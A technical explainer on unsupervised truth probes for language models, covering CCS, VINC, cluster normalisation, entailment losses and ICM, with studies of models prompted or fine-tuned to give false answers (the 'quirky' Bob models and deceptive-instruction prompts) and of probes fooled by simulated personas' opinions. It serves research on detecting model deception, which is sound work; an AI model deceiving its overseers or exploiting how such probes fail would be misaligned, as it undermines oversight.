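If two templates represent truth along different directions, a single probe can still serve both. Suppose the truth feature is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. It lies along a direction u under one template and v under the other, both of length 1, with cosine similarity c. The probe halfway between them is

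w = (u + v) / √(2 + 2c)

Under either template, a true text then has the score

w·u = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c)/2)

and a false text has the same score with a minus sign. The variance of the scores is therefore (1 + c)/2.

| Cosine similarity c | Score of a true text | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

If the directions are at right angles, the variance halves, but the probe can still give matching scores under both templates. The information about truth disappears only as the directions become opposite. This case is idealised, since real activations also contain other features along u and v, but it means that a low cosine similarity isn't by itself a reason to reject a template. Even in Poulis and colleagues' experiment, the sharp drops for simple city statements occurred only at certain layers.

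The loss of variance still matters, because unsupervised methods favor features with high variance. A distractor with a variance of 0.6 and the same direction under both templates would have less variance than truth under either template alone, but more when the templates are combined and their truth directions are at right angles.

### Normalising each template

Normalising each template separately, as Burns and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues did, prevents the probe from learning which template it is seeing. Suppose one template ends in "Yes" or "No" and another in "True" or "False", and one number in the activation responds more strongly to the first pair of words:

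| Text ends in | Original value | After subtracting means over both templates | After subtracting each template's own means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "No" | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| "True" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "False" | −1 | 1 | 0 |

When the templates share means, the values left after subtracting them are opposite within each pair, as the CCS loss requires. A probe could use these values to answer "Yes" to every question under the first template and "False" to every question under the second. This pattern is the exclusive-or of template and answer word. It remains even after erasing each of them separately, but subtracting a separate mean for every combination of the two removes it.

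The drawback is that a new template needs its own batch of texts before the probe can score any of them. A mean estimated from n independent texts has a standard error of 1/√n times the standard deviation of the individual values, which is one fifth of that standard deviation for 25 texts and one tenth for 100. The batch also needs a reasonable mix of true and false texts for each answer word.

### Choosing templates, layers and tokens

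A small set of easy, labelled statements can show which templates can share a probe. The experimenter trains one supervised probe per template and tests it on held-out statements under every template. If a probe fails under its own template, that template should be left out. If two probes work under each other's templates, those templates can share a probe. If each works only under its own, training separate unsupervised probes and combining their scores is safer. This check shows whether a supervised probe can detect truth, but not whether truth is prominent enough for CCS to find, and the results may not carry over to harder statements.

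A reasonable starting set would contain several general requests for a judgement, with different wording and answer words. Poulis and colleagues' results suggest leaving bare statements out of this set, or training a separate probe on them. Misleading prefixes are more useful for testing a probe than for training it.

The same comparison should cover several layers. Poulis and colleagues found that an explicit question sometimes made truth readable only at a later layer, or lowered the best AUROC, so a layer chosen on bare statements may be too early. Later layers are also risky because they are closer to the model's output. In Burns and colleagues' misleading-prefix test, CCS stayed accurate on UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, which produces the output.

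For contrast pairs in a model that processes text from left to right, the probe must read activations at the answer word or a later token, since the activations before the answer are identical across the pair. The answer doesn't have to come last. Burns and colleagues put "positive" or "negative" before an Amazon review and used the text's final token, and CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy. That test used DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions, so the result needs to be checked on other models.

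### Averaging scores instead of forcing agreement

An explicit agreement penalty, such as VINC's invariance term, is riskier than pooling. The example of a cluster in which the model can evaluate only half of the paraphrases extends to templates, with any share f in place of one half. The truth feature's centroid variance is then f² on each side of the pair, and its within-cluster variance is f(1 − f). With all the weights at 1, VINC's objective for truth is

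2f² + 2f² − 2f(1 − f) = 6f² − 2f

| Share of templates under which the model evaluates statements | Without the invariance term | With the invariance term |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| Half | 1 | 0.5 |
| One third | 0.44 | 0 |
| One quarter | 0.25 | −0.13 |

A direction along which nothing varies also scores 0, so if the model evaluates statements under only a third of the templates, the truth direction scores no better than one that carries no information. An agreement penalty makes sense only for templates that have already passed the check with labelled statements.

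Averaging the scores of separate probes avoids this problem, because no probe has to fit a template under which the model doesn't evaluate the statement. It works best if the probes make different mistakes. If three probes are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Averaging scores also limits the influence of an uncertain probe, whose scores are near 0.5.

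Each probe has its own sign ambiguity, so the signs must match before averaging. Canavan and colleagues combined many random probes or principal components by adding one probe at a time, with weight 1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and weight −1 otherwise. This rule needs no labels, but it leaves the sign of the whole ensemble undecided.

Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the probes share, so if every template leads its probe to track political leaning, the average will too. On the PolitiFact statements, the one exception was ensembles of principal components. But Canavan and colleagues found that, across all their tests, ensembles helped only partly.

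## Varying personas and stated opinions

A prompt may also contain a character who has an opinion about the answer. If the model represents that opinion prominently, an unsupervised probe can learn it instead of the truth. Requiring consistent output when the opinion changes but the facts do not penalizes such a probe. However, some changes of persona also change the facts or the question the model has to answer.

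### Which changes leave the answer alone

| Change | Example | Effect on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander's opinion | "Alice thinks the review is positive." | None |
| A new premise | "The children are playing in water" before "The children are wet" | May change it |
| A fictional setting | "In this novel, Paris is the capital of Italy." | May change it |
| A first-person question | Anna and then Ben asks "Do I live in France?" | Depends on who is asking |
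| A question about the character | "Does Bob think that Lyon is the capital of France?" | Depends on Bob's beliefs |
| An instruction to lie | "Assess the following statement incorrectly." | Reverses the response requested, but not the fact |

Of these changes, only a bystander's opinion always leaves the correct answer the same, but the opinion can still be evidence. Suppose a model gives a review a 60% chance of being positive, and an expert who is right 90% of the time then calls it negative. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.17, or a probability of 14%. Had the expert called it positive, the probability would have risen to 93%. Both estimates are reasonable, but an invariance penalty would count against a probe that reported both.

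The conflict is much smaller on easy questions. If the model starts at 99%, the same two opinions give 92% and 99.9%. The best choices are therefore characters with no special expertise and questions the model can answer confidently by itself.

### How premises move a probe's score

Irrelevant text before a statement can change the statement's score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before a hypothesis and measured how the hypothesis's score changed. They then replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters.

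The table gives results for supervised probes on Llama-2-7B, using school science questions. The last two columns compare how far irrelevant text moved the score with how far the real premises moved it, so a value of 1 means both moved it equally far.

| Probe's training data | Score with supporting premises | Score with no premises | Score with contradicting premises | Shift from unrelated premises | Shift from random characters |
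|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| With premises | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

On average, both probes responded to real premises in the right direction. But for the probe trained without premises, random characters changed the score about as much as relevant information did. Training with premises roughly halved that error.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama-2-13B's activations for supporting premises towards "false" along the probe's direction. This lowered the scores of hypotheses that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points, which suggests that the model uses this direction when it draws inferences.

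If the probe's score changes when a prompt includes Alice's opinion, the extra text may have caused the change rather than the opinion. A fairer comparison uses two prompts that both include an opinion and differ only in the opinion stated.

When a prompt labelled a premise "incorrect", a model could follow that label or its own evaluation of the premise. Instruction tuning made OLMo-7B more likely to follow the label in its later layers. A prompt that asserts an opinion as fact may therefore have more influence than one that attributes it to a bystander.

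### Alice's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues repeated their banana/shed experiment with an opinion in place of the random word. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert at classifying film reviews whose answers everyone copies. A randomly chosen opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", followed the review. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Alice's opinion was the same in both texts of a contrast pair.

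Because Alice's opinion was random, a probe that predicted it perfectly would classify only half the reviews correctly. CCS, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla-70B all predicted her opinion accurately but the reviews' sentiment poorly. The CCS runs also varied less than in the banana/shed experiment.

One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL required several. The effect appeared at every layer of Chinchilla that the researchers tested, so choosing a different layer would not have solved the problem.

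These results don't establish that the probes tracked Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same scores by detecting whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. In their prompts, the answer agrees with Alice exactly when the words match. A sentence such as "Alice doubts that it is positive" would distinguish between the two explanations, because the answer "positive" would match her word but contradict her opinion.

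Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect in smaller models. On Mistral-7B, adding Alice's opinion reduced most CCS probes to chance accuracy on sentiment, but only a few of them tracked her opinion. Accuracy is therefore worth measuring against both the true sentiment and the opinion, since a probe that stops tracking one does not necessarily track the other. In the other models they tested, Alice's opinion often distracted the probes, though less than in Chinchilla.

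### Alice's errors about companies

In Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment with Alice, the model had to infer her answer. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options, and half the texts were about companies. The prompt began with three examples, in which Alice classified an album correctly and two companies incorrectly. It explained that she always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't include her opinion on the final text.

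The researchers resolved each probe's sign ambiguity using only the texts on other topics, so a probe that followed Alice would be right on those topics and wrong on companies. Almost half of the 50 CCS runs produced such a probe, although the runs differed only in their starting weights. PCA and k-means remained accurate on companies.

The wording of the prompt makes this result harder to interpret. Each text ended with a sentence such as "Alice says 'Choice 2'". If Alice always gives the wrong answer for companies, then the sentence with the wrong choice truly reports what she says. A probe that tracked the truth of the whole sentence would look as if it tracked Alice's opinion. Ending each text with "The correct choice is" instead would remove the ambiguity.

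Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate, and none had the near-zero accuracy on companies that a probe following Alice would have. The prompt did change the models' own answers, lowering zero-shot accuracy on companies from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. This result favors CCS, since most probes on Mistral-7B stayed accurate while the model's output followed Alice.

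They think size is the most likely explanation, because Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. If so, larger models may represent a character's implied views more prominently, and the problem could get worse with scale. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Giving every question both opinions

When each question comes with only one opinion, a probe that follows Alice satisfies the CCS loss as well as one that follows the truth. We can change this by writing each question twice, with opposite opinions, and requiring the same answer both times. For a favorable review, this gives four texts:

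| Alice's opinion | Answer in the text | Truth probe | Alice probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | "positive" | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | "negative" | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | "positive" | 1 | 0 |
| Negative | "negative" | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows form one contrast pair and the last two form another. As with the random words, both probes have a CCS loss of zero. But the truth probe gives "positive" for both pairs, while the Alice probe gives "positive" for the first and "negative" for the second, so a penalty on the squared difference between pairs is 0 for the truth probe and 1 for the Alice probe.

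A probe that always contradicts Alice also has a penalty of 1. So does one that detects matching words, because it gives the same scores as the Alice probe. The penalty therefore works whichever explanation of Farquhar and colleagues' result is correct.

Using one opinion of each kind works better than drawing two at random. In the earlier VINC example with two paraphrases, a randomly drawn word still scored higher than truth, 4 to 3.8. If the distractor is instead 2 in one version and −2 in the other, its average is always 0, so its variance and negation terms are 0. Its invariance term is −8, which makes the total −8.

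Normalisation can also help. The experimenter wrote the opinions and can therefore easily calculate a separate mean for each of the four combinations of opinion and answer word. Subtracting these means removes agreement with Alice, for the same reason that grouping the "Shed" texts removed the exclusive-or.

Subtracting the means doesn't remove an effect that varies between questions, such as a model deferring to Alice only when a review is ambiguous. The agreement penalty covers this case too, so the two methods are worth combining. Varying the character's name and the wording of the opinion is also useful, so that the probe doesn't learn to ignore only one sentence about one person.

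Farquhar and colleagues gave each review a single opinion, so their results demonstrate the problem but don't test this solution. It is worth trying because a character's agreement with mathematics solutions hurt most of Canavan and colleagues' methods more than formatting did.

### Removing an opinion without labelling it

Pairing requires the experimenter to know about the opinion and be able to reverse it. With existing text, such as a forum discussion, the experimenter may be unable to do either. Cluster normalisation, which helped with random words, is designed to find the distracting feature automatically.

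Laurito and colleagues first average the two activations in each contrast pair. Truth and the answer word take opposite values in the two texts, so they should cancel, leaving only what the texts share, such as Alice's opinion. They then group similar averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that needs no labels or preset number of groups.

The method then normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group. If the groups correspond to Alice's opinions, this has the same effect as using separate means in the paired design.

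The accuracies on Mistral-7B, with Alice's opinion in the prompt, were:

| Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Cluster normalisation brought CCS most of the way to the 0.85 reached by a supervised probe, but barely improved PCA. Across six models, it helped less than it had for random words, and it made the probes worse on Phi-2.

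The researchers used ordinary normalisation on the test set even for probes trained with cluster normalisation, because new data may not belong to any of the training clusters. The gain for CCS therefore came from a better probe direction rather than from special treatment of the test texts.

The method depends on the averages containing no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation. Even if it holds, small groups are a risk, and the experiments allowed groups of as few as five pairs. If the correct answers are balanced and independent, all five pairs have the same answer with probability 2 × (½)⁵, or 1 in 16. When that happens, subtracting the mean removes the information about truth from that group.

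A character who is usually right creates a larger problem. Suppose Alice is right about 90% of the reviews. In the group where she says "positive", 90% of the "positive" texts are true, and normalising within the group reduces the variance of truth from 1 to 0.36. The experiments avoided this by making her opinions random. Pairing also avoids it, because every question appears with both opinions. In existing text, however, people's opinions are often correlated with the truth.

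Laurito and colleagues also acknowledge that cluster normalisation doesn't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Alice's opinions came only from the prompt, but a model can also learn during training to give false answers for a particular character. Mallen and Belrose created 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight language models separately on 12 datasets. These models answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob, as in EleutherAI's tests of VINC.

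Bob's errors follow simple rules. In the addition task, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When classifying reviews, he calls a review positive if it contains a word from a list of positive words.

In the most demanding test, Mallen and Belrose trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They reported the share of the performance gap that each probe recovered:

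share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was an average AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling was 0.87, from a supervised probe on Alice's prompts. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, had an AUROC of 0.79 and recovered about three quarters of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

| Method | Trained on easy questions with Alice | Trained on all questions with both names |
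|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 0.75 | Not applicable |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Both unsupervised methods did much worse when the training data included Bob. Adding a second character therefore isn't enough by itself, because neither method requires a question to have the same answer under both names. The larger training set also added hard questions, so the drop may not be entirely due to Bob.

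The wording may have contributed. Four of the 12 datasets used questions such as "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?", where the correct answer depends on Bob's false belief. In another version, Mallen and Belrose varied the surrounding text but ended every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" On Mistral-7B, the share recovered after training on all prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.39 for CCS and from 0.35 to 0.67 for PCA. Both fell to −0.05, slightly below the floor, when the templates varied without this fixed ending.

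This supports ending every persona prompt with an explicit question about the facts, but doing so didn't always help. When CCS trained only on easy questions with Alice, the fixed ending lowered its share from 0.67 to 0.52.

The models still represented the correct answers when they answered as Bob. A supervised probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's prompts. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer for both names, while those in later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. CCS and PCA rarely switched.

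Probes trained to predict Bob's answers on prompts that named him still tracked those answers to some extent when the prompt named Alice, instead of switching to the model's output. A probe can therefore still detect a false set of beliefs when the prompt doesn't mention the person who holds them. Mallen and Belrose caution that a model is unlikely to keep every character's beliefs active, and fine-tuning on only two characters may have made this easier.

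A more recent method, *Split Personality Training* (2026), instead trains a persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows.

### Instructions to deceive

An instruction can make a model give false answers without any fine-tuning. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False". A neutral prompt gave no further guidance, a truthful one told the model to be honest, and a deceptive one told it to assess each statement incorrectly. For simple affirmative statements, the models' accuracy was:

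| Model | Neutral prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 92.2% |

The two smaller Llama and Gemma models mostly reversed their answers, but Mistral hardly changed. Researchers should therefore check that a deceptive prompt has changed the model's output before using the prompt to test a probe.

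Long and colleagues then trained supervised probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the answer each prompt called for. The probes worked well in the middle layers under all three prompts. Long and colleagues infer that the models preserve the facts and change their answers at a late stage.

However, they trained a separate probe for each prompt, which leaves another explanation open. Suppose a feature is 1 for true statements under the truthful prompt. If it stays at 1 under the deceptive prompt, a new probe can predict the required answer, "False", by giving the feature a negative weight. If it flips to −1, the new probe can give it a positive weight. Both probes would be equally accurate. We could tell the two cases apart by applying the probe from the truthful prompt to activations from the deceptive one. Its AUROC against the actual facts would be near 1 if the feature had stayed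 the same and near 0 if it had flipped.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The average feature values under deceptive and truthful prompts differed most around layers 10 to 16 of Llama, while those under truthful and neutral prompts were similar. But these averages included both true and false statements. In a balanced dataset, a feature that is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones averages 0 whether or not the instruction flips it. This difference therefore shows that the instruction affects the activations, but not that it reverses the representation of truth.

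Normalising each instruction's activations separately can remove a constant shift but can't undo a reversal. Deceptive instructions, like the misleading prefixes discussed earlier, are safer for testing a finished probe than for training one.

### Beliefs that the prompt doesn't control

A probe can pass all of these tests by tracking the beliefs of a coherent persona that the prompt doesn't control. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many other sets of beliefs, such as those of political groups and cultures, because doing so helps predict human writing. Mallen and Belrose consider whether a model might represent some typical persona in every context and adjust its output to suit the character in the prompt. Suppose a typical person believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A probe that tracks typical beliefs could score this false statement at 0.9 and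 its negation at 0.1, whatever Alice or Bob thinks. It would satisfy the consistency loss and have no agreement penalty. Cluster normalisation wouldn't remove the signal it tracks, because a typical person's judgement reverses between the two texts in a pair, just as truth does. The probe would be wrong only on questions that typical people get wrong.

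## Adding entailment and other logical relations

Negation, rewording, a new template and a new persona each produce another version of the same question. A probe that respects all four can still give any combination of answers to different questions. Logical relations such as entailment restrict which combinations of answers are consistent.

### What logic requires of the scores

One statement entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true, as with "Anna lives in Paris" and "Anna lives in France". The situations in which the first is true are then a subset of those in which the second is true. As *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a subset can't be more probable than the set that contains it. Similar reasoning gives limits for "and", "or" and sets of exclusive answers:

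| Relation | Constraint | If p(A) = 0.8 and p(B) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A entails B | p(A) ≤ p(B) | Violated by 0.1 |
| "A and B" | p(A) + p(B) − 1 ≤ p(A and B) ≤ the smaller of p(A) and p(B) | Between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| "A or B" | The larger of p(A) and p(B) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ p(A) + p(B) | Between 0.8 and 1 |
| Exactly one of several answers is true | The probabilities add up to 1 | Violated, since 0.8 + 0.7 is more than 1 |

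A is false with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.5. The probability that both are true is therefore at least 0.5, which is the lower limit for "and". The limits for "or" follow from the identity p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B). If a formula gives a limit below 0 or above 1, the limit is set to 0 or 1, respectively.

Two statements can both be probable even when their conjunction is not. In a fair lottery with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing, but the probability that all ten lose is 0. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* calls the mistake of assuming otherwise "conjunctivitis", a name taken from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. An experimenter who rounds each score to "true" or "false" before checking the logic makes the same mistake, so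 the constraints should apply to the scores themselves.

### Turning entailment into a loss

The simplest penalty for an entailment from A to B is

entailment loss = [max(0, p(A) − p(B))]²

where p is the probe's answer to the question, averaged over its contrast pair.

| p(A) | p(B) | Entailment loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

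This loss can't replace the CCS loss because, as the last row shows, a probe that scores everything at 0.5 violates no entailment. Training still needs the confidence loss.

The inequality should allow equal scores. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) tests whether a model gives a more specific claim a strictly lower probability than the original. That requirement would be too strict for a truth probe, which should score both statements about Anna near 1 if she lives in Paris.

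Training on logical rules is older than CCS. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) applied it to models that classify whether one sentence entails another. They enforced the rules on unlabelled examples too, and found that this could make predictions more accurate and more consistent.

If the model's own estimates break the constraints, the loss will penalize a probe that reads those estimates correctly. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured such violations in the probabilities that a Qwen model gave to the first token of its answer. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1 but were off by 0.29 on average, and those of a full set of mutually exclusive answers were off by 0.32. Violations of monotonicity, the rule behind the entailment loss, averaged only 0.03 and exceeded 0.05 in 14.5% of cases. This suggests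 that an entailment loss would seldom penalize the model's own estimates heavily. It doesn't show that the model handles entailment better than negation, because an inequality is easier to satisfy than an equation.

Recent models do well on simple conjunctions. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated "A and B" as more likely than A on the English items, and the worst of the five models tested did so 10% of the time. All five did much worse on dose-response monotonicity, where a probability should move in one direction as some quantity grows. They reversed the order in 28% to 33% of cases. Both results concern the models' answers, and the activations may be more or less consistent than the answers.

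### Using "and" to find the true group

A conjunction can resolve the sign ambiguity. Burns and colleagues suggest taking two statements, A and B, that the probe has put in different groups. If the probe has separated true from false, one of them is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. Suppose A is the true one:

| Labelling | A | B | "A and B" | "A or B" |
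|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reversed labelling gives "A and B" a 1 but A a 0, which breaks the rule that a conjunction can't score higher than either of its parts. The group containing "A and B" is therefore the false one.

Reversing every label swaps the behaviour of "and" and "or". An experimenter who knows which word is which can therefore tell the correct labelling from the reversed one. Negation can't distinguish them, because a statement and its negation have opposite labels in both.

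Burns and colleagues say that conjunctions could in principle show which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements, provided that the model can evaluate conjunctions, but they didn't use this method in their evaluations. The word "and" may shift the scores of all conjunctions in the same direction. To cancel the shift, we can compare conjunctions only with one another, using some that join two statements from the same group, for each group, and some that join one statement from each. A mixed conjunction is false, so its score should resemble the scores of conjunctions from the false group. If 70% of the mixed conjunctions point to the right group and their errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 of them will be right about 98% of the time.

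Entailments can also show which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If A entails B, the probe should satisfy p(A) ≤ p(B). Reversing the scores turns this into p(A) ≥ p(B), so every pair with a false A and a true B counts against the reversed probe. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) uses a pretraining procedure to break the same symmetry. A few dozen easy, labelled statements would also identify the true group, and they are usually simpler to obtain.

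### How many labellings remain

Finding the sign does not establish that the probe has learned truth. Ten logically independent statements, meaning that any combination of them could be true, have 1,024 possible labellings. For each labelling, we can label every "and" and "or" sentence by applying the ordinary rules to its parts, without breaking a constraint. Adding conjunctions and disjunctions therefore rules out none of the 1,024 labellings, and the same holds for the 2ⁿ labellings of any n independent statements.

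A linear probe has less freedom than this count implies, because it has to read the label of "A and B" from that sentence's activation, along the same direction it uses for A and B. Computing whether a conjunction is true can help a language model predict text, but computing whether both halves have some arbitrary property would probably help little. Compounds may therefore exclude many features in practice even though they exclude none logically, but no experiment described here tests how many.

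Entailments between the original statements do reduce the count. In a chain, each statement entails the next. Population thresholds are an easy way to build one, because "Canada has more than 200 million people" entails "Canada has more than 50 million people", and so on down. Four thresholds have 16 labellings, but only five are consistent:

| More than 200 million | More than 50 million | More than 20 million | More than 5 million | Population implied |
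|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | False | 5 million or fewer |
| False | False | False | True | 5 to 20 million |
| False | False | True | True | 20 to 50 million (correct) |
| False | True | True | True | 50 to 200 million |
| True | True | True | True | More than 200 million |

Once a statement in the chain is true, all the later ones must be true as well. The only choice is where the change from false to true occurs, and n statements have n + 1 possible places for it. Other relations between ten statements leave different numbers:

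| Relation between ten statements | Consistent labellings |
|---|---|
| None | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| Five separate entailments | 3⁵ = 243 |
| Two chains of five | 6² = 36 |
| One chain of ten | 11 |
| Exactly one statement is true | 10 |
| All ten have the same meaning | 2 |

Chains about different countries don't constrain each other. With ten countries and ten thresholds each, 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) labellings remain, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ without the chains. Links such as "Canada has more people than Norway" reduce the number further. But no set of links can exclude the labelling of a coherent simulated believer, because that labelling is also logically consistent.

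Population chains also add a distracting feature, the size of the number in the sentence. A probe could score every threshold up to 20 million at 1 and every higher one at 0, whatever the country, without breaking any chain. Adding chains with "fewer than" helps, because "fewer than 20 million" entails "fewer than 50 million", and this probe breaks the chain by scoring them 1 and 0. However, a probe that combines the number with the words "more" and "fewer" can stay consistent by treating every country as having between 20 and 50 million people, which is false. We can detect this without labels by including countries of very different sizes and checking whether the scores always switch at the same threshold.

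### Contrast-consistent ranking

The size of a number is a real danger, because unsupervised probes can find quantities of this kind. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to put items in order, for example countries by area or adjectives by intensity. They replaced yes-no questions with comparisons between items. One of their losses for two items A and B is

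min[max(0, f(A) − f(B) + m), max(0, f(B) − f(A) + m)]

where f is the probe's score and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the scores differ by at least m in either direction, so the probe must choose an order but can choose the wrong one.

Comparing two items at a time can produce a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. To prevent this, Stoehr and colleagues also tried an ordinal probe, which uses the same weights for every threshold and constants that never increase from one threshold to the next, so its scores can't rise either. The probe represents the third of four ranks as 1, 1, 1, 0, the same pattern as a consistent chain of entailments read from the weakest statement to the strongest. An experimenter could use this design to build an entailment chain into a probe instead of penalizing violations of it.

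Ranking probes generally did better than prompting on DeBERTa and GPT-2, which each have little more than 100 million parameters, and at least as well as prompting on the 7-billion-parameter MPT-7B. A loss that compares three items at a time gave the best average results. Stoehr and colleagues counted an order and its reverse as equally correct, so these results do not resolve the sign ambiguity. They also measured whether the probe had found the right quantity, such as area, rather than whether it could judge statements about that quantity.

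### Choosing among consistent labellings

When several labellings satisfy the constraints, something other than logic has to choose between them. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method by which Wen and colleagues had a model label its own data, makes the choice explicit. It searches for labels D that maximize

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the logical contradictions between labels. P(D) measures mutual predictability, meaning how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each example's label when prompted with all the other labeled examples. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

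Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair disagrees about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is. Logical consistency requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves 4 of the 16 possible labellings. Of these, mutual predictability favors the one that calls honesty and correct code more harmless, because it fits the model's concept of harmlessness. Mutual predictability also determines the sign, because the labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has learned.

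The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and compares the new total with the old one. It always keeps an improvement. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a worse result too, though less often as the search goes on.

The logical rules were very simple. For mathematics solutions and for TruthfulQA, two different answers to one question couldn't both be true. For Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, "A is better than B" contradicted "B is better than A". The table compares the accuracy of models fine-tuned on the resulting labels with that of CCS probes, and with that of models fine-tuned on existing labels:

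| Task | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The existing labels are correct for the first two tasks and are crowdsourced human judgements for Alpaca. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two signs. The ICM figures come from fine-tuning the language model rather than a probe on fixed activations, so the advantage over CCS doesn't come from logic alone.

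Removing the logical rules made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca the rules were crucial, because without them the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that the rules mainly prevent such collapses. Canavan and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a method that uses less compute than ICM. It repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back into its prompts, and it produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

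ICM fails when another concept is more natural to the model than the intended one. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They prompted the model to choose the better poem without mentioning the sun. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing. Preferring poems about the sun is consistent, since it never ranks each of two poems above the other, but so is preferring well-written poems. The researchers designed the task to be impossible, but a truth probe has the same problem whenever another consistent feature is more prominent than truth.

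### Whether the model evaluates the compound

Logical constraints help only if the model works out the truth of the new statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested this with supervised probes and statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. For negation, the probes learned from affirmative statements and then had to classify the negated versions:

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
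|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The failures are consistent with the effect of polarity and became rarer in more capable models. For compound statements, the probes were trained on single statements, both affirmative and negated. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe transferred to "and" and "or" on every topic, although results for "or" were weaker on three topics. The probes' success depended on the model's trained weights, since their AUROC on single statements was 1.0 on the trained model but between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

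These successes are less impressive than they sound, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as transfer. A model could pass without combining the two halves. If all four combinations of true and false halves are equally common, and the activation reflects only whether the second half is true, a probe would have an AUROC of 0.83 on both "and" and "or".

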